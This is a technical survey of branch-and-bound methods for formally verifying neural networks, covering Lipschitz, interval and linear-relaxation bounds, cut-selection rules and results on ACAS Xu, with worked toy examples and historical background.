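The toy network shows how a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant affects the search. If each input changes by at most 1, then |x₁ + x₂| changes by at most 2, so the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The margin at the centre of the square is 5, and no point in the square differs from the centre by more than 2 in either coordinate. The rule from shape matching therefore gives a lower bound of 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, which proves the property without any cut.

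The exact constant is hard to find for a larger network. The simplest method works out how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplies the results. Each layer of the toy network can double a change, so this method gives 4 instead of 2. The lower bound falls to 5 − 4 × 2 = −3, the same as the first interval bound, so the program has to start cutting.

Breuel's interval version of matching carries over to networks more easily, because it needs only a formula for the value, not a limit worked out by hand. A trained ReLU network is a formula made of multiplications, additions and maximums, and interval arithmetic handles all three.

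### Where the search came from

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the first branch-and-bound method in 1960 to solve optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method first ignores this requirement, which makes the problem easier and gives a bound on the best possible answer. If one of these variables comes out as 2.5, the method divides the problem into one case where it is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. The name "branch and bound" came a few years later, from work on the travelling salesman problem.

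Bunel and colleagues credit Land and Doig with branch and bound, as does *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Verifiers that split on neurons, where each ReLU can be in one of two states, most closely resemble Land and Doig's method. Splitting the range of a continuous input comes more directly from interval optimisation.

Ramon Moore developed interval analysis in the 1960s, and Eldon Hansen described a method for functions of several variables in 1980. Kearfott (1992) pointed out that many interval methods are branch-and-bound methods. In the basic method Kearfott describes, the program computes a lower bound for each region, then divides the region with the smallest bound.

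Engineers had begun to apply this kind of search to neural networks by the late 1990s. *Verification method of neural network and verification apparatus thereof*, a patent by Tateishi and Tamura based on a Japanese application of December 1997, describes a program for the car-parts maker Denso. The program checks whether a network's output stays within a tolerance of the desired output. It takes a box of inputs from a stack and uses interval arithmetic to find the range of the error. The box passes if the whole range is within the tolerance and fails if the whole range is outside it. Otherwise the program cuts the box in half and puts both halves back on the stack. Failed boxes show engineers where the network needs more training data.

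The inventors tried the program on networks that set the fan speed in a car's air conditioning. Each network had four inputs: the target air temperature, the temperatures inside and outside the car, and the strength of the sunlight. The sensors could produce about 558 billion combinations of these. They timed ordinary testing on 203,148 combinations and used the result to estimate how long it would take to test them all.

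Some boxes might never pass or fail. If the error exactly equals the tolerance at some point, a box around that point will always contain errors both above and below the tolerance. One version of the program therefore stops cutting a box when the range of the error in it is narrow enough, and labels the box a "critical point".

Later researchers seem not to have known of this work. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, ReluVal was the first system to use interval arithmetic for formal guarantees about the security of deep networks. The Denso application is also older than Zakrzewski's *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001), which Bunel and colleagues name as the earliest proposal they know of for verifying a network.

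Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, uses cells without branch and bound. It concerns a network that replaces a lookup table, for example to estimate how much fuel is in an aircraft's tanks. The method evaluates the network at the corners of a regular grid of cells, then uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how far the output could rise or fall between the corners, much as the matching searches did from the centre of a cell. If the bounds are too loose, the method makes the whole grid finer and repeats the procedure, even in cells whose bounds were already tight enough.

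In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) used the interval method, which they credit to Moore, to find every input at which a network's output reaches its maximum. Their motivation was reinforcement learning, where a network may estimate the future reward of each possible action and the controller has to find the action with the highest estimate. In one small example, a network with two inputs had two equally high peaks, and the search found both. They also evaluated the network at the midpoint of each box, because a high value there lets the program discard other boxes sooner.

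In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed that existing verifiers, even those built as logic solvers, were forms of branch and bound. Reluplex, for example, starts by giving every neuron a value. These values may break some of the network's rules, and Reluplex tries to repair the violations one at a time. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. It rules out a subproblem by dropping some of the rules and showing that even this easier version has no solution, which serves the same purpose as a positive lower bound. When it has repaired the same ReLU too many times, it splits the problem into two, one for each state of that ReLU.

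The framework let researchers compare the parts of different verifiers and combine the best ones. By 2025, according to Boetius and colleagues, branch and bound was the basis of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, the leading verifiers in recent international competitions.

No verification paper seems to take its search from shape matching. Those that give a source for the search cite Land and Doig or the literature on interval analysis. Breuel noted that his matching algorithm was close to Hansen's and that many of Hansen's convergence results also apply to it. Breuel also cites the same 2001 paper on interval arithmetic, by Hickey, Ju and van Emden, that Bunel and colleagues cite. The two searches are therefore related through interval analysis and general optimisation, and there is no sign that either field borrowed from the other.

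## Bounding the margin over one cell

The verification loop does not specify how to compute the lower bound for a cell. Some methods evaluate the network only once per cell, while others solve a large optimisation problem. Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute.

### Starting from the centre of the cell

As the toy network showed, the bound from shape matching carries over once the network supplies the Lipschitz constant:

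f(x) ≥ f(c) − K · r.

Here c is the cell's centre, r is half the length of its longest side, and K is the Lipschitz constant for changes measured by their largest coordinate. The program computes K once and then evaluates the network once per cell.

The simplest method, which multiplies the factors by which the layers can magnify a change, uses the norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix as its factor. A ReLU never magnifies a change, so for m layers

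K = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_m‖.

If we measure a change by its largest coordinate, the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Most of the literature uses straight-line distance instead. The norm is then the matrix's largest singular value, which a program can find quickly by repeated multiplication. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product of the layers' norms as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states it for convolutional layers too. With this norm, r must be the straight-line distance from the cell's centre to a corner. For a cube with n inputs, that is √n times the half-width, or 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

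The product is usually far too large because the formula assumes that the change one layer magnifies most is also the change the next layer magnifies most, which is seldom true. The formula also ignores that an inactive ReLU blocks a change completely. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that such products typically give vacuous bounds, meaning bounds too loose to prove anything. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant instead is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) point out in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*.

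A verifier can do better with a local constant, which has to hold only inside the cell. Shi and colleagues obtain one by bounding the network's derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivatives are the entries of

W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Some neurons are unstable, which means that their input may be either positive or negative within the cell, as far as the computed bounds show. Their entry in D is the whole range from 0 to 1.

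In the toy network, y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂), both hidden units are unstable over the whole square. The derivative of y with respect to x₁ is the second unit's entry minus the first's, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the same holds for x₂. These limits give K = 2, the exact constant used earlier to prove y > −5 without a cut.

Xu and Sivaranjani compute local constants with semidefinite programs, a kind of optimisation over matrices. Earlier methods solved one such program for the whole network, and the computation required grew steeply with depth. Their method solves a small program for each layer in turn, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. As the region shrinks, their constant approaches the exact constant at the region's centre. However, their regions are balls, so a verifier with box-shaped cells would first have to enclose each cell in a ball.

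Bounds on derivatives can also show that the margin's derivative with respect to some input never changes sign in the cell. The smallest margin must then occur at one end of that input's range, so ReluVal, the verifier of Wang and colleagues, needs to examine only the two ends and never has to cut that range.

### DeepGO's sawtooth

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built a whole verifier, DeepGO, on Lipschitz constants. Suppose that only one input varies, from a to b. DeepGO evaluates the network at both ends. Moving inwards from either end, the margin cannot fall faster than K per unit, so it must stay above two lines that slope down from the ends. The lines meet at the height

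(f(a) + f(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2,

which is a lower bound for the interval. The amount subtracted is again K times the half-width, but the starting value is the average of the two ends instead of the value at the centre.

DeepGO next evaluates the network at the input where the lines meet, which divides the interval in two and gives each part a higher bound. It keeps repeating this step on the interval with the lowest bound, so the lines form a sawtooth that rises towards the curve from below. The search stops when the lowest point of the sawtooth is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value found.

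DeepGO handles several inputs by nesting these searches. Each time it tries a value for the first input, it runs a complete search over the second, and so on. If every search takes ten evaluations, three inputs take 1,000 and eight take 100 million. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the number of varying inputs as the method's main restriction.

DeepGO needs only the network's outputs and a value for K, so it can handle sigmoid and softmax layers as well as ReLUs. Ruan and colleagues used it to compute the output ranges of six networks with two inputs each. DeepGO took 15.1 seconds on a laptop for the network with six layers. In earlier published tests on a faster workstation, the solver-based tool SHERLOCK took almost ten minutes for the same network, and Reluplex timed out. Ruan and colleagues also let eight pixels of a digit image take any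 value, in networks of up to 19 layers. For one image of a zero, they report that a network's confidence, originally 99.95 per cent, could fall no lower than 74.36 per cent.

Such guarantees can fail if K is too small, because the "lower bound" may then lie above the true minimum. A verifier that relies on that bound is not sound. To speed up the search, DeepGO can estimate K by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points it has already evaluated and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but the search stops after finitely many points and may stop before that happens. For example, the function |x| between −1 and 1, which two ReLUs can compute, equals 1 at both ends. The slope measured between those ends is zero, even though the function drops to 0 in the middle. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis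 on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same estimate.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic needs no Lipschitz constant. Suppose the inputs to a layer have ranges with centres m and half-widths r, one of each per coordinate. The layer's outputs before the ReLU then have ranges with

centres Wm + b and half-widths |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Bounding a cell this way takes about as much work as evaluating the network twice.

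The resulting bound is never worse than the one from the product of norms, if both methods measure a change by its largest coordinate. Each layer's values can differ from those at the cell's centre by at most the layer's norm times the difference in the previous layer, and a ReLU cannot increase the difference. The two bounds can be equal, as on the toy network, where both were −3.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of interval arithmetic with a small steering network. Its inputs are the distance x to another aircraft, from 4 to 6, and that aircraft's approach angle y, from 1 to 5. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20.

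| | y from 1 to 5 | y from 1 to 3 | y from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3y | 11 to 27 | 11 to 21 | 17 to 27 |
| x + y | 5 to 11 | 5 to 9 | 7 to 11 |
| Output by plain intervals | 0 to 22 | 2 to 16 | 6 to 20 |
| True output | 6 to 16 | 6 to 12 | 10 to 16 |

Over the whole cell, plain intervals give an output from 0 to 22, which does not prove the property. The output could reach 22 only if the first unit were 27 and the second 5, but the first reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same x and y. Researchers call this the dependency problem. Cutting the range of y in half narrows the output to between 2 and 20, which is just enough to prove the property.

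The same error can occur at the output of a classifier. If a program bounds the correct score and a rival score separately and then subtracts, it ignores what the two scores have in common. It should instead subtract the rival's row of weights from the correct class's row in the last layer and bound the difference as a single output. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) recommend this in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

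### Carrying formulas instead of numbers

ReluVal reduces the dependency problem by passing formulas through the network. In the steering example, both hidden units are positive throughout the cell, so their ReLUs change nothing. The output is then

(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y,

which ranges from 6 to 16. This is the exact range, and ReluVal finds it without a cut.

ReluVal bounds every neuron's value with two linear formulas in the network's inputs, one from below and one from above. To get the lower formula for a neuron in the next layer, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower formula of the neuron the weight comes from, and each negative weight by the upper one. Wang and colleagues call the pair of formulas a symbolic interval and report that symbolic intervals remove 85.67 per cent of the overestimation that plain intervals produce. Symbolic intervals take more computation than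 plain ones because every formula has one coefficient per input. This makes little difference with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but it multiplies the work several hundredfold for an image.

If a neuron is active throughout the cell, both of its formulas pass through the ReLU unchanged, and if it is inactive throughout, both become zero. No single linear formula describes an unstable neuron, so ReluVal generally replaces the lower formula with 0 and the upper formula with its largest possible value. This discards all information about how the neuron depends on the inputs. In the toy network, both units are unstable over the whole square, so ReluVal replaces each with the range from 0 to 4, and the bound on y is again −8.

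### Enclosing a ReLU between straight lines

A linear relaxation keeps part of the dependence by enclosing an unstable ReLU between straight lines. Suppose the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and call its output p. The graph of p = max(0, z) is flat from z = l to z = 0 and then rises to the height u. It bends upwards, so it lies below the line that joins its two ends. That line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), and therefore

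p ≥ 0,  p ≥ z,  p ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three conditions enclose a triangle with the ReLU's graph as its two lower sides. The gap between the upper line and the graph grows until z = 0 and then shrinks again. At z = 0 the ReLU gives 0 and the upper line has the height

−ul/(u − l),

so this is the largest gap. With l = −4 and u = 4 it is 16/8 = 2.

In the toy network, write s for x₁ + x₂, which lies between −4 and 4. The first unit is at most (s + 4)/2 and the second is at most (−s + 4)/2. When we add these limits, s cancels:

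y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (−s + 4)/2 = −4.

The lower bound on the margin is therefore 1, which is exact, and the program proves the property without a cut. Unlike with plain intervals, any change that raises the limit on one unit lowers the limit on the other by the same amount.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced Neurify, a verifier that adds linear relaxation to ReluVal's formulas. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the error can be as large as u when ReluVal replaces the upper formula with a number, but is at most −ul/(u − l) with the relaxation's upper line. If the input lies between −1 and 9, the largest error falls from 9 to 0.9. On average, the relaxation removed 59.64 per cent more of the overestimation than symbolic intervals did.

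There are two main ways to turn these lines into a bound on the margin. The program can pass all the triangles to a linear programming solver, as the verifier Planet does. The solver finds the smallest margin that satisfies every condition at once, but this is slow in a large network. The program can instead keep only one lower line for each neuron and calculate a bound without a solver.

### Working backwards from the margin

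The best-known methods of this second kind are CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, and DeepPoly. Both work backwards from the output. For an unstable neuron, they use the upper line given above and a single lower line, p ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The calculation has four steps.

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each neuron with one of its lines. To keep the result below the margin, use the lower line where the neuron's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
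3. Replace each z with its formula, Wx + b, in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The result is a linear function that lies below the margin throughout the cell:

f(x) ≥ A₁x₁ + … + A_n x_n + d.

Its smallest value over a box is easy to find. With c as the centre of the cell and r_j as the half-width of coordinate j, it is

A₁c₁ + … + A_n c_n + d − (|A₁|r₁ + … + |A_n|r_n).

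This resembles the Lipschitz bound, but with a separate slope for each input instead of one worst-case constant. The backward order also preserves more of the dependence between neurons, so contributions to the same input from different parts of the network can cancel before the program uses any ranges, as s did in the toy network.

The lines require limits l and u for every hidden neuron. The program computes these limits layer by layer, starting from the first, by treating each neuron as the output and running the same calculation on the layers before it. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, the total work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one backward pass takes about as long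 as computing a gradient, the basic operation of network training.

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give a much better one. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical hidden units, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, x). Its output is p − q, which is always 0. The weight of p is positive, so p gets the lower line, and q gets the upper one:

p − q ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − ½)x − ½.

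The smallest value over the cell is −1 with α = 0 or α = 1, and −½ with α = ½. No choice of α gives the true value of 0, because the lines for p and q don't account for the two being equal. Relaxing several neurons jointly, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* does for selected groups, can reduce this kind of error.

CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. In the example with two identical units, Fast-Lin's rule gives α = ½ and a better bound than CROWN's, but CROWN's bounds are usually better on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with Fast-Lip, which uses local Lipschitz constants, by searching for the largest perturbation radius that each could certify. The networks classified MNIST digits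 and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over 100 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the rival.

| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons: radius | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 |
| Time per image | 2.2 s | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons: radius | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 |
| Time per image | 20.3 s | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

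CROWN certified a radius almost four times as large as Fast-Lip's on the digits and about 21 times as large on the photographs. Even a local Lipschitz constant describes the steepest slope anywhere in the region, in any direction, which makes the bound looser, especially in the deeper network.

Later verifiers no longer use a fixed rule for α. *Fast and Complete* adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to make the lower bound as high as possible. It can stop at any time, because every intermediate choice of slopes gives a valid bound. If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with all the triangles. But the slopes also affect the limits of neurons in later layers, so adjusting the slopes and limits together can give a better bound than the linear program.

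The backward calculation works for any operation that has a linear function below it and another above it. Li and colleagues list relaxations for sines, square roots and products, among others. For a product of x and y, for instance, one valid lower limit is

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,

where l_x and l_y are the smallest values of x and y in the cell. It holds because (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative.

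### How quickly the bounds tighten

Each cut produces smaller cells, so a bound is more useful if it approaches the true minimum quickly as a cell shrinks. With a fixed Lipschitz constant K, the error is at most K times the cell's radius r, so halving the radius halves this limit.

Plain intervals behave the same way. Wang and colleagues prove that dividing every input range into N equal parts reduces the excess width of the output range to at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original region and L describes how fast the computed intervals widen. L can be larger than the network's own Lipschitz constant. In the steering example, the excess is twice the width of the x range plus twice the width of the y range, so it falls from 12 to 8 in each half after the cut. It stays above zero as long as the cell has any width, even though both neurons are active everywhere and the network is just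 the linear function x + 2y.

A linear relaxation also improves in proportion to the cell's width while a neuron remains unstable. The largest gap, −ul/(u − l), is at most a quarter of the range u − l, with equality when zero is the midpoint. Halving the cell's width roughly halves the range and therefore this limit on the gap. Once a neuron is stable, it has no gap. If every neuron is stable over the cell, the linear function equals the margin, and its minimum over the cell is the exact minimum margin.

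The table compares the lower bounds on the toy network and the two identical units by showing how far each falls below the true minimum. For the identical units, the cell has half-width r and is either centred at 0, where both units switch on, or entirely where x is positive.

| Method | Toy network, whole square | Identical units, cell centred at 0 | Identical units, x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
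| Lipschitz, product of norms | 4 | 2r | 2r |
| Lipschitz, local derivatives | 0 | r | 0 |
| Plain intervals | 4 | r | 2r |
| Symbolic intervals | 4 | r | 0 |
| Linear relaxation, best α | 0 | r/2 | 0 |

The methods that track the neurons' states are exact in the last column, and this case becomes more common as the search goes on. If we divide the toy square into a 100 by 100 grid, the line on which the units switch crosses the interior of only 100 of the 10,000 cells. In the others, symbolic intervals and linear relaxations give the exact minimum.

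Smooth activation functions such as tanh never become exactly linear, so some gap always remains between the curve and its chord. For a short chord, this gap shrinks with the square of the chord's width, so halving a small cell divides the gap by about four.

### A tight bound on few cells or a cheap bound on many

When the error is proportional to the width of the cell, a bound with half the error can settle cells twice as wide. With d inputs, one such cell replaces up to 2^d smaller ones. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so a bound with half the error could take up to 32 times as long to compute per cell without slowing the search. The reduction in cells is smaller in practice, because some inputs matter much less than others and the search cuts finely only where the margin is low.

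Bunel and colleagues tested an approach that takes more computation. After every split, their program can solve new linear programs for the limits of all the hidden neurons, which makes every triangle smaller. They found that the improvement was not proportional to the number of limits they updated, and that on some problems updating only some of the layers was enough.

Graphics processors (GPUs) have shifted the balance towards bounds that are quick to compute. A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for many cells at once, while linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel. Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cells simultaneously. In *Fast and Complete*, replacing most of the linear programs with backward passes made the search about 30 times faster than a basic version that used linear programs. That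 search split neurons instead of input ranges, and it still called the solver when necessary to check whether a combination of neuron states was possible.

A verifier can also start with a fast test and do more work only if that test is inconclusive. For control problems, Li and colleagues describe a sequence in which α,β-CROWN first runs an attack to search for a counterexample, then computes a single bound for the whole region, and splits the region only if both steps are inconclusive.

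### Improvements since 2025

A bound that is too low to prune a cell still limits where in the cell a counterexample could be. The margin is at least A₁x₁ + … + A_n x_n + d, so it can be zero or negative only where this linear function is zero or negative. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to shrink cells without splitting them.

Suppose both inputs of a cell lie between 0 and 2, and the program has found that f(x) ≥ 3 − x₁ − x₂. The lower bound on f over the cell is −1, so the program cannot prune it. But any counterexample must have x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3. Neither input can exceed 2, so both must be at least 1. The program can therefore discard three quarters of the cell and continue with the square where both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The same calculation works for any number of inputs, and its running time grows in proportion to that number.

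A smaller cell also gives tighter limits for the hidden neurons. In a large network, a verifier usually computes these limits once at the start, because repeating the backward passes for every cell would take too long. But each limit comes from a linear function of the inputs, so the verifier can store that function and quickly minimise it again over the smaller cell. In a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per cell, compared with 10 seconds for repeating the passes.

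A more precise version keeps the slanted boundary instead of rounding the remaining region out to a box. For each neuron, it minimises a linear function over the part of the box on one side of a plane. This reduces to maximising a concave, piecewise-linear function of one variable, so the program only has to sort the points where the pieces meet. When there are several planes, it adjusts one variable at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy. On some benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 per cent. Clipping is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition.

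Other recent bounds help less with a search over boxes. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) handles input regions that are Euclidean balls. Ordinary backward propagation relaxes the network over the box around such a ball, and *SDP-CROWN* can tighten this relaxation by a factor of up to √n for n inputs. The gain comes from excluding the part of the box outside the ball, so it doesn't apply when the cell is itself a box.

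*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the limits of the hidden neurons from sampled inputs, which gives narrower ranges and so tighter linear bounds. In a worked example, sampling the output directly gave a range from −34.02 to 18.83, whose upper end was below the true maximum. Linear relaxation with sampled limits gave −34.4 to 24.23. These bounds hold only with a stated probability, so a verifier that uses them to prune cells may discard a counterexample.

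## Choosing which cell to open and where to cut it

If a cell's lower bound is not high enough to prune it, the program has to choose which input's range to cut. The choice matters even in the small steering network, where x lies between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. With plain intervals, cutting the range of y once was enough to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Cutting the range of x instead gives limits of 20 and 21 for the two halves, so the program would have to cut again.

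A bad cut also multiplies later work. If the network ignores one of its inputs, cutting that input's range produces two cells with the same bound as before, and the program then has to make the useful cut in both. Ten successive wasted cuts on every branch would turn one cell into 1,024.

### Choosing the input

The simplest rule is to halve the longest edge of the cell. Bunel and colleagues use it in their basic method, BaB. It takes almost no computation, but it ignores the network, and the result depends on the units. An edge measured in feet would look far longer than one measured in radians unless the user first put both on a common scale.

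ReluVal, the verifier of Wang and colleagues, uses the network's derivatives to choose which input to cut. It computes a range for the output's derivative with respect to each input, takes the largest absolute value in that range, and multiplies it by the width of the cell along that input. This influence score is an upper bound on how much the input alone can change the output within the cell, and ReluVal cuts the input with the highest score. In the steering network the derivatives are 1 for x and 2 for y, so the scores are 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 4 = 8, and ReluVal would cut y. The paper's pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper end of the derivative's range instead of the largest absolute value. Taken literally, that would give a score of zero or less to any input whose increase can only lower the output, even if its effect is large.

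An influential input is not always the one that makes the bound loose. Take the margin

f = x + p − q + 0.4,

where p and q are the two identical units max(0, y) from the previous section, x lies between 0 and 4, and y between −1 and 1. Since p and q always cancel, the smallest margin is 0.4. The best linear relaxation of p − q is −0.5, so the computed bound is −0.1. All of the error comes from y, and cutting at y = 0 removes it, because both units are then stable in each half. The longest edge and the influence score both point to x.

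| Rule | Score for x | Score for y | Input to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | 4 | 2 | x |
| Influence | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | x |
| Trial cut, worse half | −0.1 | 0.4 | y |

The last row shows the rule in BaBSB, the improved method of Bunel and colleagues. For each input, the program tries the cut, computes a fast lower bound for each half, and scores the cut by the lower of the two bounds, because it has to settle both halves. It then makes the cut with the highest score. Bunel and colleagues mention that a cut could instead be scored by the higher bound or by the product of the two, as in work on integer programming.

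The trial bounds are used only to rank the cuts, so they can be rough. BaBSB computes them with a formula by Wong and Kolter that takes one backward pass through the network once the limits of the hidden neurons are known. After choosing a cut, it calls a linear programming solver to compute tighter bounds for the two new cells. Each decision requires two trial bounds per input, which makes ten for ACAS Xu but would make 1,568 for an MNIST digit.

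In 2019, Royo and colleagues proposed a method that uses shadow prices. In linear programming, the shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best value changes as the constraint loosens or tightens. For example, if a solver has computed a neuron's upper limit, the shadow price of the constraint x₁ ≤ 2 shows how fast that limit would fall if 2 were lowered slightly. According to Bunel and colleagues, the method uses this sensitivity to find the input whose range most affects the limits of the unstable neurons. The ReCIPH rule in the verifier PyRAT estimates each input's influence from the coefficients in the symbolic bounds that PyRAT has already computed.

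### When no cut is necessary

ReluVal never has to cut an input's range if the output only rises or only falls as that input increases. It instead replaces the range with its two endpoints, which leaves cells with one fewer dimension.

If the program needs only the smallest margin, it can also use the sign of the derivative to choose which endpoint to keep. In the steering network, the output rises with both x and y throughout the cell. The highest output is therefore at x = 6 and y = 5, and evaluating the network there gives the exact maximum of 16. In the toy network, y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂), the shortcut fails when the cell is the whole square, because each derivative can be anything from −1 to 1. It works in the quarter where both inputs are positive, because both derivatives are −1 there.

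The shortcut depends on guaranteed ranges for the derivatives. Slopes measured at a few sample points are not enough, because a derivative could still change sign between them.

### Which cell to open next

When the region is safe, the order in which the program opens cells doesn't change how many it must open. The pruning threshold is always zero, so whether a cell can be pruned depends only on that cell, and the program has to settle every cell. Order matters when the region is unsafe, because the search can stop at the first counterexample.

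Bunel and colleagues open the cell with the smallest lower bound first because it seems most likely to contain a negative margin. But bounds are loosest on large cells, so a large cell may have the lowest bound even though a smaller one contains the counterexample. Depth-first search instead always opens one of the most recently created cells. It quickly reaches small cells with tight bounds, but it may spend a long time in a part of the region that turns out to be safe.

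Depth-first search needs much less memory than a search that always opens the cell with the worst bound. When every cut makes two halves, depth-first search works on one and stores the other, so after 40 cuts in a row it is storing about 40 cells. The worst-bound search may have to store a large share of all the cells it has created.

In image matching, the order also affects the number of cells, because finding a good placement early helps to prune the rest. Breuel compared best-first and depth-first search in *A Comparison of Search Strategies for Geometric Branch and Bound Algorithms* (2002). His best-first program opened the cell with the highest upper bound on the number of matched points, and stopped when a placement in that cell reached the bound. His depth-first program opened the deepest cell, kept the best placement found so far, and stopped only when no cells were left. He ran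 both programs on random point sets with varying amounts of clutter and on edge points from photographs of objects.

Depth-first search used 50 to 200 times less memory and took only slightly longer. Memory mattered because each waiting cell stored its own list of pairs of template and picture points that could still match. Breuel also found that these lists quickly became short. They averaged a little over two picture points per template point, and checking such a list was 2.4 to 3.75 times faster than looking up nearby points in a standard data structure.

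The exact order in which cells are opened matters less for verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which bounds tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor. A strict depth-first search, which opens one cell at a time, would leave almost all of the processor idle. However, when one cell in a large batch contains a counterexample, the program may have bounded thousands of others unnecessarily.

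### What better cuts did for ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues tested their methods on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, using one processor core and a two-hour limit per property. BaBSB settled 185 of them (98.40 per cent) within one hour, while Reluplex settled 149 (79.26 per cent) in the full two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

Part of this gap may come from the software, since Reluplex used the free linear programming solver GLPK and BaBSB used the commercial solver Gurobi, which Bunel and colleagues describe as potentially faster. BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose the cut, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB's trial cuts needed about a tenth as many cells as BaB's longest-edge cuts. The trial cuts did not increase the time per cell, which was 1.81 seconds for BaBSB and 2.11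 seconds for BaB, presumably because the linear programs took most of the time in both.

On the same subset, the average time per subproblem varied widely between methods. Reluplex took 0.30 seconds and the solver-based verifier Planet only 0.0015 seconds, but both had to explore many more subproblems.

ReluVal made similar progress with bounds that take less computation. Wang and colleagues report that it was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, and that within four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not resolved after more than five days.

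These results are now out of date. In the competition figures that Zhou and colleagues list in their work on Clip-and-Verify, the verifier nnenum proved 139 ACAS Xu properties in 2021. In 2024, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each proved 138, PyRAT proved 137 and Marabou proved 134, with a limit of about two minutes per property. By the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues reported, three verifiers could settle all 186 properties. The best verifiers therefore no longer differ in how many ACAS Xu properties they can settle, but the benchmark can still be used to compare how many cells they need.

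### Cutting away the part already proved

The rules above use the bound of a cell only to decide whether to prune it and where to cut. Clip-and-Verify also uses the linear function behind that bound,

f(x) ≥ A₁x₁ + … + A_n x_n + d,

to remove parts of the cell in which the function is positive. The previous section showed one such step, and a short calculation shows how far it can go in general.

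Let L be the lower bound for an unsettled cell, so that L is zero or negative, and let wᵢ be the cell's width along input i. The linear function equals L at one corner of the cell. Moving away from that corner along input i raises the function by |Aᵢ| per unit, and moving along any other input can only raise it further or leave it unchanged. Beyond a distance of |L|/|Aᵢ|, the function is therefore positive whatever the other inputs are. Any counterexample must lie closer to the corner, and the width shrinks to

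the smaller of wᵢ and |L|/|Aᵢ|.

Zhou and colleagues give an equivalent formula and prove that it gives the smallest box containing every point in the cell at which the linear function is zero or negative.

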